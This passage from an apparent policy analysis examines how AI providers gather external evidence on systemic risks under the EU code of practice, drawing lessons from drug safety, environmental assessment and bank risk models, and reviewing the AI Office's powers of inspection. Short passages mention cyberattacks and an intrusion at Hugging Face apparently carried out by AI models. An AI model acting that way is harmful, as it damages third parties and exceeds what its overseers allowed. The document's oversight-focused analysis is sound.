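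This suggests that companies add little by analysing data that a competent regulator is already screening. It does not show that drug companies are poor at finding risks, because the scheme covered only selected substances and companies could report concerns in other ways. For AI, it would make more sense for one body to analyse the public incident collections thoroughly and for providers to contribute what only they have, such as usage figures, near misses and test transcripts.

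### Periodic reports, master files and inspections

Drug companies also submit periodic safety update reports, in which they reassess a medicine's benefits and risks in light of everything they have learned. The reports are normally due every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, although regulators can set a different schedule. They are generally not meant for urgent news, which companies have to communicate separately (EMA, 2026).

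Companies must include sales volumes in these reports, along with any prescription data they have and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. Regulators can then compare the number of reactions with the amount of use, although under-reporting still distorts the result. AI providers know how many requests their hosted models handle. If they gave the AI Office these figures in a common format, analysts would have the denominator that incident databases lack.

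The pharmacovigilance system master file describes who is responsible for this work, which databases the company searches, which contractors it uses and how it checks quality. The company must give the authorities a copy within seven days of a request. It must also audit the system regularly and record the main findings in the file. It may remove a finding only after fully correcting the problem, so inspectors can see which known weaknesses remain. Providers could easily add similar notes to their Frameworks, for example that their literature search does not yet cover Chinese-language sources.

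EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025) reports 59 inspections of companies with medicines authorised for the whole EU. Inspectors examine a company's staff, systems and facilities, then select one or more medicines and trace particular pieces of information through each step of the company's process. They do not repeat its scientific work. An inspector of an AI provider might similarly choose an important paper on AI-assisted hacking and ask when the provider's search found it, who read it and whether it changed a test.

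The ten inspections requested by EMA's medicines committee produced 87 findings: 29 major, 58 minor and none critical. Two of the major findings concerned literature screening. Even companies with a precise weekly duty and long experience sometimes make mistakes in the search, so mistakes are at least as likely under the much vaguer wording of Measure 3.1. The figures do not measure how common such failures are, because regulators choose many of the companies they inspect according to risk. They also do not show whether the faulty searches missed a real danger.

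### What an environmental assessment must contain

Directive 2011/92/EU, as amended in 2014, requires an environmental impact assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, such as motorways, large power stations and some factories. Under Article 5, the developer's report must contain the information the authority reasonably needs to reach a conclusion, "taking into account current knowledge and methods of assessment". Competent experts must prepare the report. The authority must have access to enough expertise to examine it, and must ask for more information if necessary.

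The directive does not prescribe databases or a search frequency. Instead, it lists what has to appear in the report, and several of the requirements in Annex IV address problems that also arise in AI risk assessment:

- a baseline, including how the environment would probably develop without the project;
- the combined effects of the project and other existing or approved projects;
- the forecasting methods or evidence used, the difficulties in compiling the information and the main uncertainties;
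- a list of the sources used.

The baseline serves the same purpose as p₀ in the cyber case, and the rule on combined effects guards against risk building up through many small increases. The Code does not expressly require a list of sources like the directive's.

Authorities that hold relevant information, such as flood records or surveys of protected species, must make it available to the developer, so the developer does not have to gather everything itself. The developer can also ask the authority for an opinion on the report's scope and level of detail, which gives it more certainty before it spends money on surveys. A provider unsure whether the demanding reading of Measure 3.1 applies would benefit from a similar opinion from the AI Office.

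The authority then publishes the report and consults other public bodies and the public, who have at least 30 days to comment. A bird-watcher might, for example, point out that cranes rest on a field every October, which a consultant who visited only in June would have missed. The authority must take the comments into account and explain publicly how it did so. Residents and environmental organisations with a sufficient interest can challenge the decision in court.

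Local knowledge of this kind has no close equivalent for many AI risks, because a downloadable model may affect people anywhere, not just identifiable neighbours along a known route, as a road does. The AI Office receives the full Model Report but the public does not, and publishing it could reveal commercial secrets or help attackers. But those reasons for secrecy are weaker for some parts of the evidence. For example, a provider could publish the list of papers it read about hospital cyberattacks without revealing how to carry one out, and outsiders could then point out what was missing.

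### The Waddenzee test

EU law sets a much stricter standard for projects that might damage protected nature sites in the Natura 2000 network. Under Article 6(3) of the Habitats Directive, authorities may normally approve such a project only after establishing that it will not adversely affect the site's integrity.

The leading judgment, *Waddenzee* (case C-127/02, 2004), concerned mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a tidal area on the Dutch coast. The EU Court of Justice held that the assessment must identify every aspect of the project that could affect the site's conservation objectives, in the light of "the best scientific knowledge in the field". Authorities may give permission only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about the absence of harmful effects. The fishing had gone on for many years, but it needed a new licence each year, and the Court treated each licence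 as a separate project that could require an assessment.

The Court made the standard more explicit in *Sweetman* (C-258/11, 2013), a case about a planned road near Galway, Ireland, that would have destroyed around 1.5 hectares of protected limestone pavement. An assessment must have no gaps, and its findings must be complete, precise and definitive enough to remove all reasonable scientific doubt. A developer therefore cannot treat a lack of data as evidence that a project is harmless.

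A later Dutch case showed the danger of relying on a shared assessment. A national programme let authorities approve farms and other sources of nitrogen near protected sites, based partly on an overall assessment and on expected reductions in pollution. In 2018, the Court accepted that a shared assessment could be enough if it removed all reasonable doubt for each site, but held that authorities could not count the benefits of future measures that were still uncertain. The highest Dutch administrative court struck the programme down in 2019, which disrupted thousands of projects.

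If the *Waddenzee* test applied to AI, the provider in the cyber case could probably never release its model, because it cannot remove all reasonable doubt about the number of attackers. It may not know that number even to within a factor of ten. The test under the Code is instead whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin. Even the Habitats Directive allows exceptions for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and the state compensates for the damage.

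The judges could also demand completeness because each site has defined borders and conservation objectives, which let an ecologist list the species and habitats to examine. There is no comparable list of everything a general-purpose model might affect.

Two narrower lessons do carry over. A provider can apply the rule against gaps to each path to harm in its risk model, so that every step has either supporting evidence or an explicit statement that evidence is missing. As in the Dutch case, it should also not count protections that do not exist yet. For example, a provider that expects European hospitals to replace their outdated software next year should not lower its risk estimate until there is good evidence that they are doing so.

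### The quality of developers' statements

Reviewers commonly grade environmental statements with a method that Norman Lee and Raymond Colley developed in Britain. Two people independently grade individual tasks, such as describing the baseline, from A to F, then combine these grades into an overall grade and discuss any differences. Adam Barker and Christopher Wood reported in 1999 that reviewers considered 71% of mid-1990s statements from eight EU countries satisfactory, up from 50% of those from the early 1990s.

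The improvement suggests that developers, consultants and authorities learned from practice, but more than a quarter of the later statements still fell short. The EU did not require competent experts or adequate expertise at the authority until the 2014 amendment, almost three decades after its first directive on the subject. The first Model Reports will probably also vary in quality. The AI Office could speed up learning by publishing anonymised examples of good and poor evidence gathering.

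A well-written environmental impact statement can still make wrong predictions. In 1991, Ralf Buckley compared predictions in Australian statements with the impacts measured after construction. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% means that the prediction matched the measured impact. Accuracy averaged 33% where the impact was more severe than predicted and 53% where it was as severe as predicted or milder. Buckley could include only predictions that were specific enough to test and had monitoring data, so the result may not apply to the rest. Buckley's finding is still a good reason for providers to make predictions that someone can check later, such as the number of attacks on hospitals that will involve their model in its first year.

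### The four inputs to banks' risk models

Operational risk is the risk of losses from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include fraud, computer failures and lawsuits. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed to cover this risk. The Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from the main financial centres, called this the advanced measurement approach. The EU included the approach in its banking law.

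The model had to use four inputs. Each has a counterpart in the cyber case:

| Input | What the bank used | Counterpart for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Internal losses | At least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the approach | Incidents and near misses involving its own models |
| External losses | Losses at other banks, particularly rare and severe ones | Incidents involving other companies' models |
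| Scenario analysis | Expert estimates of severe events that might not have happened yet | Expert estimates of a large attack on hospitals |
| Business environment and internal controls | Factors such as growth, staff turnover and audit results | Changes in attackers' tools, hospital defences and the provider's safeguards |

Measure 3.1 lets a provider choose which methods to use, but a bank could not leave out any of the four inputs. It could decide how to weight them, provided its approach was credible, transparent, well documented and verifiable. One way to set the weights was to use credibility formulas, which combine a company's own record with the experience of others. The bank also had to say when it used external data and how it adjusted them, and have this process independently reviewed. Over time, it was supposed to compare its scenarios with actual losses.

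Most banks had too few severe losses to satisfy the rules, so they needed data from competitors. In 2002, while the Basel Committee was still drafting the rules, a group of banks founded ORX, a non-profit association for exchanging loss data. Members report each loss of €20,000 or more in standard categories. ORX removes the names, combines the records and returns the pooled data to members. Because members must report all such losses, the pool is less biased towards newsworthy events than a collection of press reports.

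The regulation gave banks a strong reason to join the pool, because they needed external loss data for their models and only banks that contributed their own losses could get the pool's data. By contrast, a signatory of the Code can choose a different method from Measure 3.1's list and not share its near misses. If the AI Office normally expected signatories to use comparable external incident data for the most serious risks, a similar exchange would become much more attractive to them.

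However, anonymity would be harder to protect in an AI exchange. Many banks suffer similar frauds, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI models, so members might recognise a competitor from the description of a single incident. Banks can also measure their losses in money, while an AI provider would have no common unit for comparing a leaked database with an attempted intrusion or a manipulated election.

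### Why the Basel Committee abandoned the models

The models had to estimate a loss so large that the bank would exceed it in only one year out of 1,000. The data were nowhere near sufficient for this. Suppose a bank has one loss a year above €1 million, and larger losses become rarer according to a power law with exponent α. The one-in-1,000-year loss is then about

€1 million × 1,000^(1/α).

If α is 1, the result is €1 billion. Ten years of records would contain about ten such losses, and an estimate of α based on them would typically be off by about 0.3. The result falls to about €200 million if α is 1.3 and rises to about €19 billion if it is 0.7. Two competent teams with the same records could therefore justify capital requirements that differ almost a hundredfold.

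External data and expert scenarios could narrow the range, but they also gave banks more choices. A bank could select different loss records, scale them differently or give more weight to an optimistic scenario. It also had a financial interest in a low estimate, which reduced the capital it had to hold. In a 2016 consultation, the Basel Committee concluded that the approach was too complex. It also found that the wide range of modelling practices had made banks' results hard to compare and weakened confidence in their capital ratios.

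In December 2017, the Committee replaced the models with a standard formula based mainly on a bank's income and past losses. The formula takes 12% of the first €1 billion of an income-based indicator, 15% of the part from €1 billion to €30 billion and 18% of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, this gives €270 million. Under the international standard, supervisors can adjust this figure for the bank's losses over ten years. The EU's version, which has applied since January 2025, leaves past losses out of the calculation, although larger banks must still record them.

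Gareth Peters, Pavel Shevchenko and colleagues argued in 2016 that the Committee's proposed formula responded poorly to a bank's actual risks and could produce unstable capital requirements. A simple formula also gives a bank less reason to study how a large fraud might happen. The Committee had decided that it needed comparable results, even if they were less detailed.

AI regulation could fail in a similar way. Each provider defines its own tiers, chooses its own evidence and decides how much weight to give it, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions about equally dangerous models. The AI Office could reduce this problem by asking all providers to assess the same few scenarios, such as a ransomware attack on 100 hospitals, and to report the same types of intermediate figures. It could then see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the strength of defences or the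 model's ability.

A standard formula would not work for AI at present. Banks and supervisors had years of loss records to calibrate theirs, and income is at least a rough indicator of how much a bank can lose. Nobody has established a similar indicator for AI. Training computation determines which models the law presumes to pose systemic risk, but it is a poor predictor of how many people will use a model to attack hospitals. The banking experience is a better argument against false precision than against gathering the four kinds of evidence, since many banks kept exchanging loss data after the models no longer served a regulatory purpose.

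### Whether AI risk is too new for these models

A critic of these comparisons could argue that the older regimes deal with familiar hazards. Regulators had seen drugs damage livers and roads destroy habitats many times before they wrote detailed rules. Frontier AI models have existed for only a few years, change within months and may cause harm in ways that nobody has observed. Detailed search duties could therefore produce a lot of evidence about older models and leave staff less time to test new ones.

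This argument is strongest against using statistics from other models. A ratio calculated from reports about an old model is weak evidence about a new model with different abilities. Banks could not reliably estimate a one-in-1,000-year loss from their own records, and AI providers have far less data on events that may be more severe.

This objection has less force against borrowed procedures, because the older regimes were partly a response to ignorance. The first European directive on medicines dates from 1965, a few years after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Regulators did not have EudraVigilance until 2001. A new active substance still reaches the market without any record of ordinary use, which is why the first periodic safety reports are the most frequent. Under the *Waddenzee* judgment, scientific uncertainty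 counts against the project and does not excuse the developer from an assessment.

A provider can keep a search log, a list of sources and a record of known gaps, and make someone responsible for updating them, even in a field without a long history of accidents. These measures are arguably more useful when knowledge changes quickly, because a dated log shows which assumptions the provider made before a new incident disproved them. They also cost little compared with training and testing a frontier model.

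This reply is only partly convincing. Inspectors can check a literature search for a medicine because they know its name, the main databases and what counts as a case. AI does not yet have agreed model identifiers, incident definitions or a way to share near misses. Until it does, a strict weekly duty modelled on the one for medicines would mostly test whether providers had run a search, not whether they had found the important evidence.

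## What providers have published about their evidence gathering

Outsiders can't trace a single article through an AI provider's records, as inspectors can with a drug company's, so they have to judge the provider's evidence gathering by its published frameworks, system cards and risk reports. A provider can use these documents to name the sources it consults, describe how it searches them, report what it found and explain how the findings affected a decision. A reported finding, or a decision that changed because of one, is evidence that someone did the work, while a list of sources only states what the provider has committed to consult.

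### From safety policies to compliance documents

The leading developers wrote their first frameworks before the Code existed. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with the Code's measures. It used OpenAI's April 2025 version and Anthropic's May 2025 version. The Code came out in July, so neither company could have written that version to describe how it carries out Measure 3.1.

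Providers have since published newer documents, partly because of a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires frontier developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks. Anthropic responded in December 2025 with a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, Anthropic uses the framework for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" (Anthropic last updated the summary there in July 2026). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and uses it both as its Californian framework and as the public summary of its Framework under the Code.

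Google appears to have no separate compliance document. It updated its existing policy instead, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

The change is clearest at xAI. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), written for the Californian law, covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, about a month before the Code's rules became enforceable, also covers harmful manipulation and uses much of the Code's vocabulary.

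The table compares how these four signatories describe their risk assessments in general terms.

| Provider and document | External sources named | Method or frequency | Findings reported | Effect on a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | External research and data, literature reviews, market analyses, experts, other deployed models | No search method or frequency | None | No example |
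| xAI, June 2026 framework | All eight methods in Measure 3.1 | No search method; full risk assessment at least once a year | None | No example |
| Google DeepMind, risk management process | External research, experts, other public models, past incidents | Reviews model-independent information "as appropriate" | None | Explains how some evidence would count, without an example |
| Anthropic, Transparency Hub | Outside experts, academic researchers, information sharing between companies | Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | In separate Risk Reports | No example in its overview of risk assessment |

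Microsoft and Amazon have also published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes both among its twelve companies' policies. Their February 2025 versions compare a model's abilities with those of existing tools, which requires some market analysis, but they predate the Code by five months. Mistral, another signatory, is not among the twelve. It may still have a framework, because the Code requires signatories to publish summaries only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

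### Complete lists and selective ones

xAI has the most complete list in the table, but it is also one of the least informative. It names the eight methods in the same order as Measure 3.1 and in nearly the same words. It also keeps the phrase "such as", so it doesn't commit xAI to any particular method. A reader learns that xAI knows about the duty, but not who searches, where they look or how they choose between the methods.

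The yearly assessment doesn't establish how often xAI searches for external evidence either. A provider that finished its assessment on 30 June 2026 and gathered external evidence only once a year would have missed the intrusion at Hugging Face, which became public in July, and might not consider it until mid-2027. xAI allows for smaller evaluations at other times, for example after a serious incident or when it has reason to believe that its justification has materially changed, but someone has to follow outside events to notice such a change.

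OpenAI's list is shorter and looks more like a description of its own practices. Its section on risk analysis doesn't mention incident databases, trend forecasts or consultation of lay people. OpenAI lists incidents at other companies among the factors for the yearly review of its framework. Its commitment to consult experts is also weaker than it first appears. OpenAI writes that its risk assessments "draw on" internal and external experts, but in the section on outside experts it writes only that it "may solicit" their input.

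The published evidence is thinnest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but describes its approach to manipulation as early-stage. It considers monitoring after release a better response to many manipulation risks than testing before release. That may be true of influence operations, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But monitoring data come too late to inform the release decision. Surveys or experiments on how people respond to persuasion could still inform it.

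OpenAI's tiers also depend on external evidence. Its lowest cyber tier includes models whose help is equivalent to "publicly available resources", so placing a model there requires knowing what those resources can do. Estimating p₀, the success rate of attackers without the new model, requires the same information. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021, but it gives no date for cyber offence. If the public resources include the latest downloadable models, a strong release by a rival could move an unchanged OpenAI model into a lower tier.

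### Outside testers and outside evidence

Companies often mix model testing with model-independent evidence when they describe outside involvement. When an independent laboratory tests a new model, the results belong under Measure 3.2 because they are about that model. A police officer who explains how ransomware gangs choose hospitals provides model-independent evidence under Measure 3.1, even if the company pays for the interview.

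Much of the published record concerns testing. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of its work under the Code, mentions outside experts who test its models, joint work with the American and British AI institutes, and the Frontier Model Forum. It also reports that the company has worked with national cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure since May. These organisations would know a great deal about the state of European defences. OpenAI says it gave them access to its most advanced cyber models, but does not say what it learned from the organisations or whether this affected a risk estimate.

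Anthropic's overview is somewhat clearer on this point because it lists the outside experts who help Anthropic develop threat models (descriptions of who might cause harm and how) separately from the organisations that test its models. Threat modelling is a natural place to use external evidence, though Anthropic doesn't name any assumption there that the experts persuaded it to change.

### Cyber offence in Google's process

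Google publishes enough about its procedure to show where outside evidence could affect the assessment of a single risk. For cyberattacks, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. Google identifies risks using relevant external research alongside its own expertise. Cyberattacks are one of its four risk domains.
2. It tests the model to see how close it is to a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Expert assessments may help to set an earlier alert threshold. Google also reviews model-independent information "as appropriate", and may test more often if AI is progressing faster than its safety buffer allows for.
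3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk, with outside experts "as needed", and plans its response. It may wait until the model reaches the critical level to choose specific safeguards, in light of the threats at that time.
4. For a model that has reached the critical level, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers, among other things, what other public models can do, what safeguards they have, and how frequent and severe related events have been.

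The fourth step contains the most specific use of external evidence in any of the four documents, but for cyberattacks it applies only to models that have reached the critical level. Google DeepMind has added lower "tracked" levels, which also trigger an assessment of the remaining risk, but not for cyberattacks. If a model has reached no critical or tracked level, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

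In the cyber case, the new model's 8-hour task horizon is well below the 40-hour tier. If Google's critical level were also 40 hours, a sharp rise in attacks on hospitals would not affect the acceptance decision unless it had already led Google to change its tests or thresholds. The Code requires providers to take external evidence into account in that decision too. Google may regard the review in the second step as sufficient, but it is hard to tell from the published text how a worrying outside finding would change the result for a model that scores below the threshold.

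In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the update overall but objects that Google doesn't say when it would involve outside experts, what they would do or what information they would receive. The post contrasts this with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

### Published cases of evidence in use

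Frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so evidence of what it actually did is more likely to appear in reports on particular models and incidents. For example, Google DeepMind states in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it carried out a structured risk assessment under the previous version of its framework. The statement describes completed work and not just plans, but it doesn't show which outside sources mattered to the assessment.

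OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a more informative example. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a new test from recently disclosed software flaws. The card shows why OpenAI needed this outside evidence, how it used the evidence to design the test, and what it found. The result confirmed OpenAI's existing judgment of the model.

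The new flaws helped OpenAI measure only the model's ability. To trace the risk from that ability to harm at a hospital, a system card would also need outside evidence about attackers and defences.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts for similar behaviour and published the results. The public can therefore see which outside event prompted the company to act, what it did and what it found. A list of the sources that Anthropic consults would not show this.

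These cases are a biased sample, because companies are more likely to publish an investigation that went well or that they would have had to disclose anyway. The cases show that some providers sometimes use outside evidence, but not that they do so for every systemic risk.

### What METR's sample adds

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for a hypothetical developer. METR based it mainly on the Code and placed it in the public domain for companies to reuse. Its section on model-independent information is no better than xAI's, because it contains only a short introduction and the eight methods. The template is more useful on what happens to the evidence after it is gathered.

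For each risk, it has a form for predicting when the developer will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far. The developer gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its forecast, along with its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. On this form, the provider in the cyber case, which expected to cross its next tier in 5 to 23 months, would have to state how likely it considered each end of that range. OpenAI's public summary contains no such forecast, although the Code requires one in the full Framework.

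The sample also uses evidence about other companies' models to define its biological tier. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all treated their models, as a precaution, as if they might have reached an equivalent level. METR therefore presumes that a model with similar scores on biological benchmarks has reached the tier, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much AI helps people, indicates otherwise.

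Hong and colleagues published their trial of novices about six months later. A developer using METR's sample wording would have to decide whether the trial's result overturns the presumption, but the wording includes no rule for deciding. The result probably does not overturn it, because the range of plausible effects includes more than a doubling of success. A better version would state in advance which result would be reassuring enough, for example a range with an upper limit below a 50% increase in success.

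METR's November 2025 revision of the sample marks which parts come from the Code, which from the Californian law and which are METR's own additions. METR reads the Code as requiring each Framework to describe how the company will carry out Commitments 2 to 6, which include Measure 3.1. METR cautions that it doesn't consider the sample state-of-the-art or believe that the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company that copied it would not necessarily meet the Code's standard.

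Neither version gives an example of a finished search. An invented entry for the cyber case could read: "On 2 November, two reviewers searched three incident collections and published police reports for AI-assisted intrusions into European hospitals in the past year. They found 20. We assume that 5% to 50% of such intrusions become public and that one attempt in ten succeeds, so we estimate 400 to 4,000 attempts. We have added outdated hospital software to our practice networks and will repeat the search monthly." An entry like this would be short and give attackers almost no help, and outside experts could point out sources that the reviewers had missed.

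### How much to infer from silence

The published documents are only part of the record. OpenAI calls its framework a summary, and the AI Office receives fuller versions of both Frameworks and Model Reports. Providers also talk to the Commission directly. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reported discussions in April about models not yet available in the EU. A company may have good reasons to leave things out, since an expert may have spoken in confidence and a detailed threat model could help an attacker.

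A rough calculation shows how much an outsider can infer from what a provider publishes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a provider searches carefully. If 90% of careful providers and 80% of careless ones would publish a list of the eight methods, seeing the list raises the chance only to 53%. Now suppose 40% of careful providers would publish a dated account of a search and its results, but only 4% of careless ones would, because they would have to invent it. Seeing such an account raises the chance from 50% to 91%, and not seeing one lowers it to 38%.

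The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds as long as careless providers can easily copy a list and many careful ones keep their findings private. In that case, if a provider hasn't published findings, that is a reason to ask it for more detail, but weak evidence that it neglected the work.

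## How the AI Office can check the work

The AI Office sees more than the public does because signatories give it unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports, except for redactions to the reports that national security laws require. But even these documents contain much more about how a provider tested its model than about how it searched for external evidence. To check the search, officials will usually have to request records that providers don't submit automatically.

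### What a Model Report shows

Measure 7.3 sets out what a Model Report must contain on risk identification, analysis and mitigation. Samwald and colleagues wrote detailed items for model evaluations but no separate item for the information gathered under Measure 3.1.

| What an official might want to know | Model evaluations | External evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider did | How it ran and scored each evaluation, and which tasks it used | How it identified the risks, with no express duty to name the sources searched |
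| What it found | All results relevant to understanding the risks | Whatever appears in the risk modelling, the risk estimates and their justification |
| The raw material | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | No express item |
| Who did the work | The access and resources that internal and outside teams had | No express item |

In the cyber case, the report might estimate 400 to 4,000 serious attempts on European hospitals a year, based on incident records. An official would see the range and probably the main assumptions. But the report could leave out that the reviewers searched only in English, set aside an inconvenient police report, or did the reading a week after management approved the release. The provider must also attach available reports from its independent evaluators and security reviewers, but the Code doesn't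 require it to attach reports from an expert panel on criminal behaviour.

An official could argue that the report must contain more. Measure 7.3 requires the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", and gathering external evidence is one of the five elements of that analysis. The list that follows is a minimum because it starts with "including". A provider could reply that the drafters described evaluations in detail and would have done the same for external evidence if they had wanted it in the report. The official's argument seems stronger, but it would not settle how much detail the provider must give.

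### Records that providers keep until asked

Measure 10.1 covers documents that signatories keep and provide to the AI Office on request. Signatories must draw up detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations, and keep them for at least ten years after the model's release. The search for external evidence comes instead under a looser duty to "keep track of" the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of the risk assessment. Signatories don't have to keep this information in one place, and can wait to compile it until the AI Office asks.

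An account that a provider compiles after a request may make the work look tidier than it was. Officials should also ask for the original material, such as exported search results, emails and meeting notes, with their dates. Some of this material may no longer exist, because the Code states its ten-year retention period directly after the list of detailed descriptions and gives no period in the passage on processes and key decisions. A provider could also argue that rejecting one police report was not a "key decision".

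### The Commission's powers

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

**Documents and information.** Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines, and specify the information required. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The article also lets a provider answer through its lawyers, but the provider remains fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

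Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The evaluation must serve either to assess compliance, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can ask a provider to comply with its obligations too, but in the text adopted in 2024 that clause names only Articles 53 and 54, not Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. The Commission would therefore struggle to use the clause to order a better literature review.

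**Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the Act's rules, inadequate answers under Article 91, refusal of access under Article 92 and failure to carry out measures under Article 93, although some commentary gives a lower one for failing to supply information. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing an information request.

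The Commission cannot fine a signatory simply for breaking Measure 3.1, because the Code is voluntary. It would have to find that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, for instance by failing to assess systemic risks as Article 55 requires. A poor search could be part of the evidence for that breach. The Commission could more easily fine a provider for a false answer about the search, because it would only have to show that the provider intentionally or negligently supplied incorrect information.

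*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. An information request restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time taken by a court case. A provider that deleted its search records after two years could therefore be unable to defend itself.

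### Why access to the model reveals little about the search

The implementing regulation allows evaluators to receive a model's weights and source code, use the infrastructure that hosts it, and inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and can stop the provider from watching the evaluation by making it switch off logging.

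None of this would show how well the provider read the literature. Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One spends three months reading about attacks on hospitals, while the other relies on its benchmarks. Evaluators could spend weeks measuring p₁, an attacker's chance of success with the model's help, without learning which company had done the reading. The evidence of a search is in the staff's files and memories, so Article 91 is the most useful power for checking it.

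An evaluation can still give an indirect clue about whether the provider gathered this evidence. If officials find that the model easily exploits outdated hospital software, and several public incident reports had described that kind of attack, they can ask why the provider's own tests left it out. The provider may have missed the reports, or it may have read them and had a good reason to choose different tests.

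Article 92 also allows a structured dialogue about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures before the AI Office requests access. Officials could use it to interview the people who gathered the evidence. However, Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a provider's offices, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, and the AI Office is seeking advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. An embedded team could see how a company uses outside research if its mandate covered more than testing the model.

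### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers before the authorities.

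The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had sent safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models but not to others, because it was already in close contact with them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, how developers use outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

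In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks by their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. It is unclear whether the two companies were among the recipients in August or received separate requests later.

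As Uuk reported on 24 November, the Commission has since also asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission does not appear to have announced any findings or fines as a result of the August requests.

Measure 3.1 is not among the known topics. The question about outside safety recommendations comes close, but a company can consider every recommendation it receives without searching for other evidence. The November question about changes to risk assessment is more useful because, to answer it, each company has to connect specific events with specific decisions. The Commission could ask other providers how the same events changed their assessments, since Measure 3.1 also covers incidents at other companies.

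### Staff, experts and people who report problems

In June 2026, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Their expertise should help the office check evidence on cyber offence, but will probably help less with public surveys about manipulation. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

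The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include risk assessment methods, misuse and cyber offence, according to the European Commission. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk if a simple majority approves. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members authorise this, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. Twenty experts could therefore authorise such a request if they suspected that a company had overlooked an important body of research, provided the panel needed the information for its tasks.

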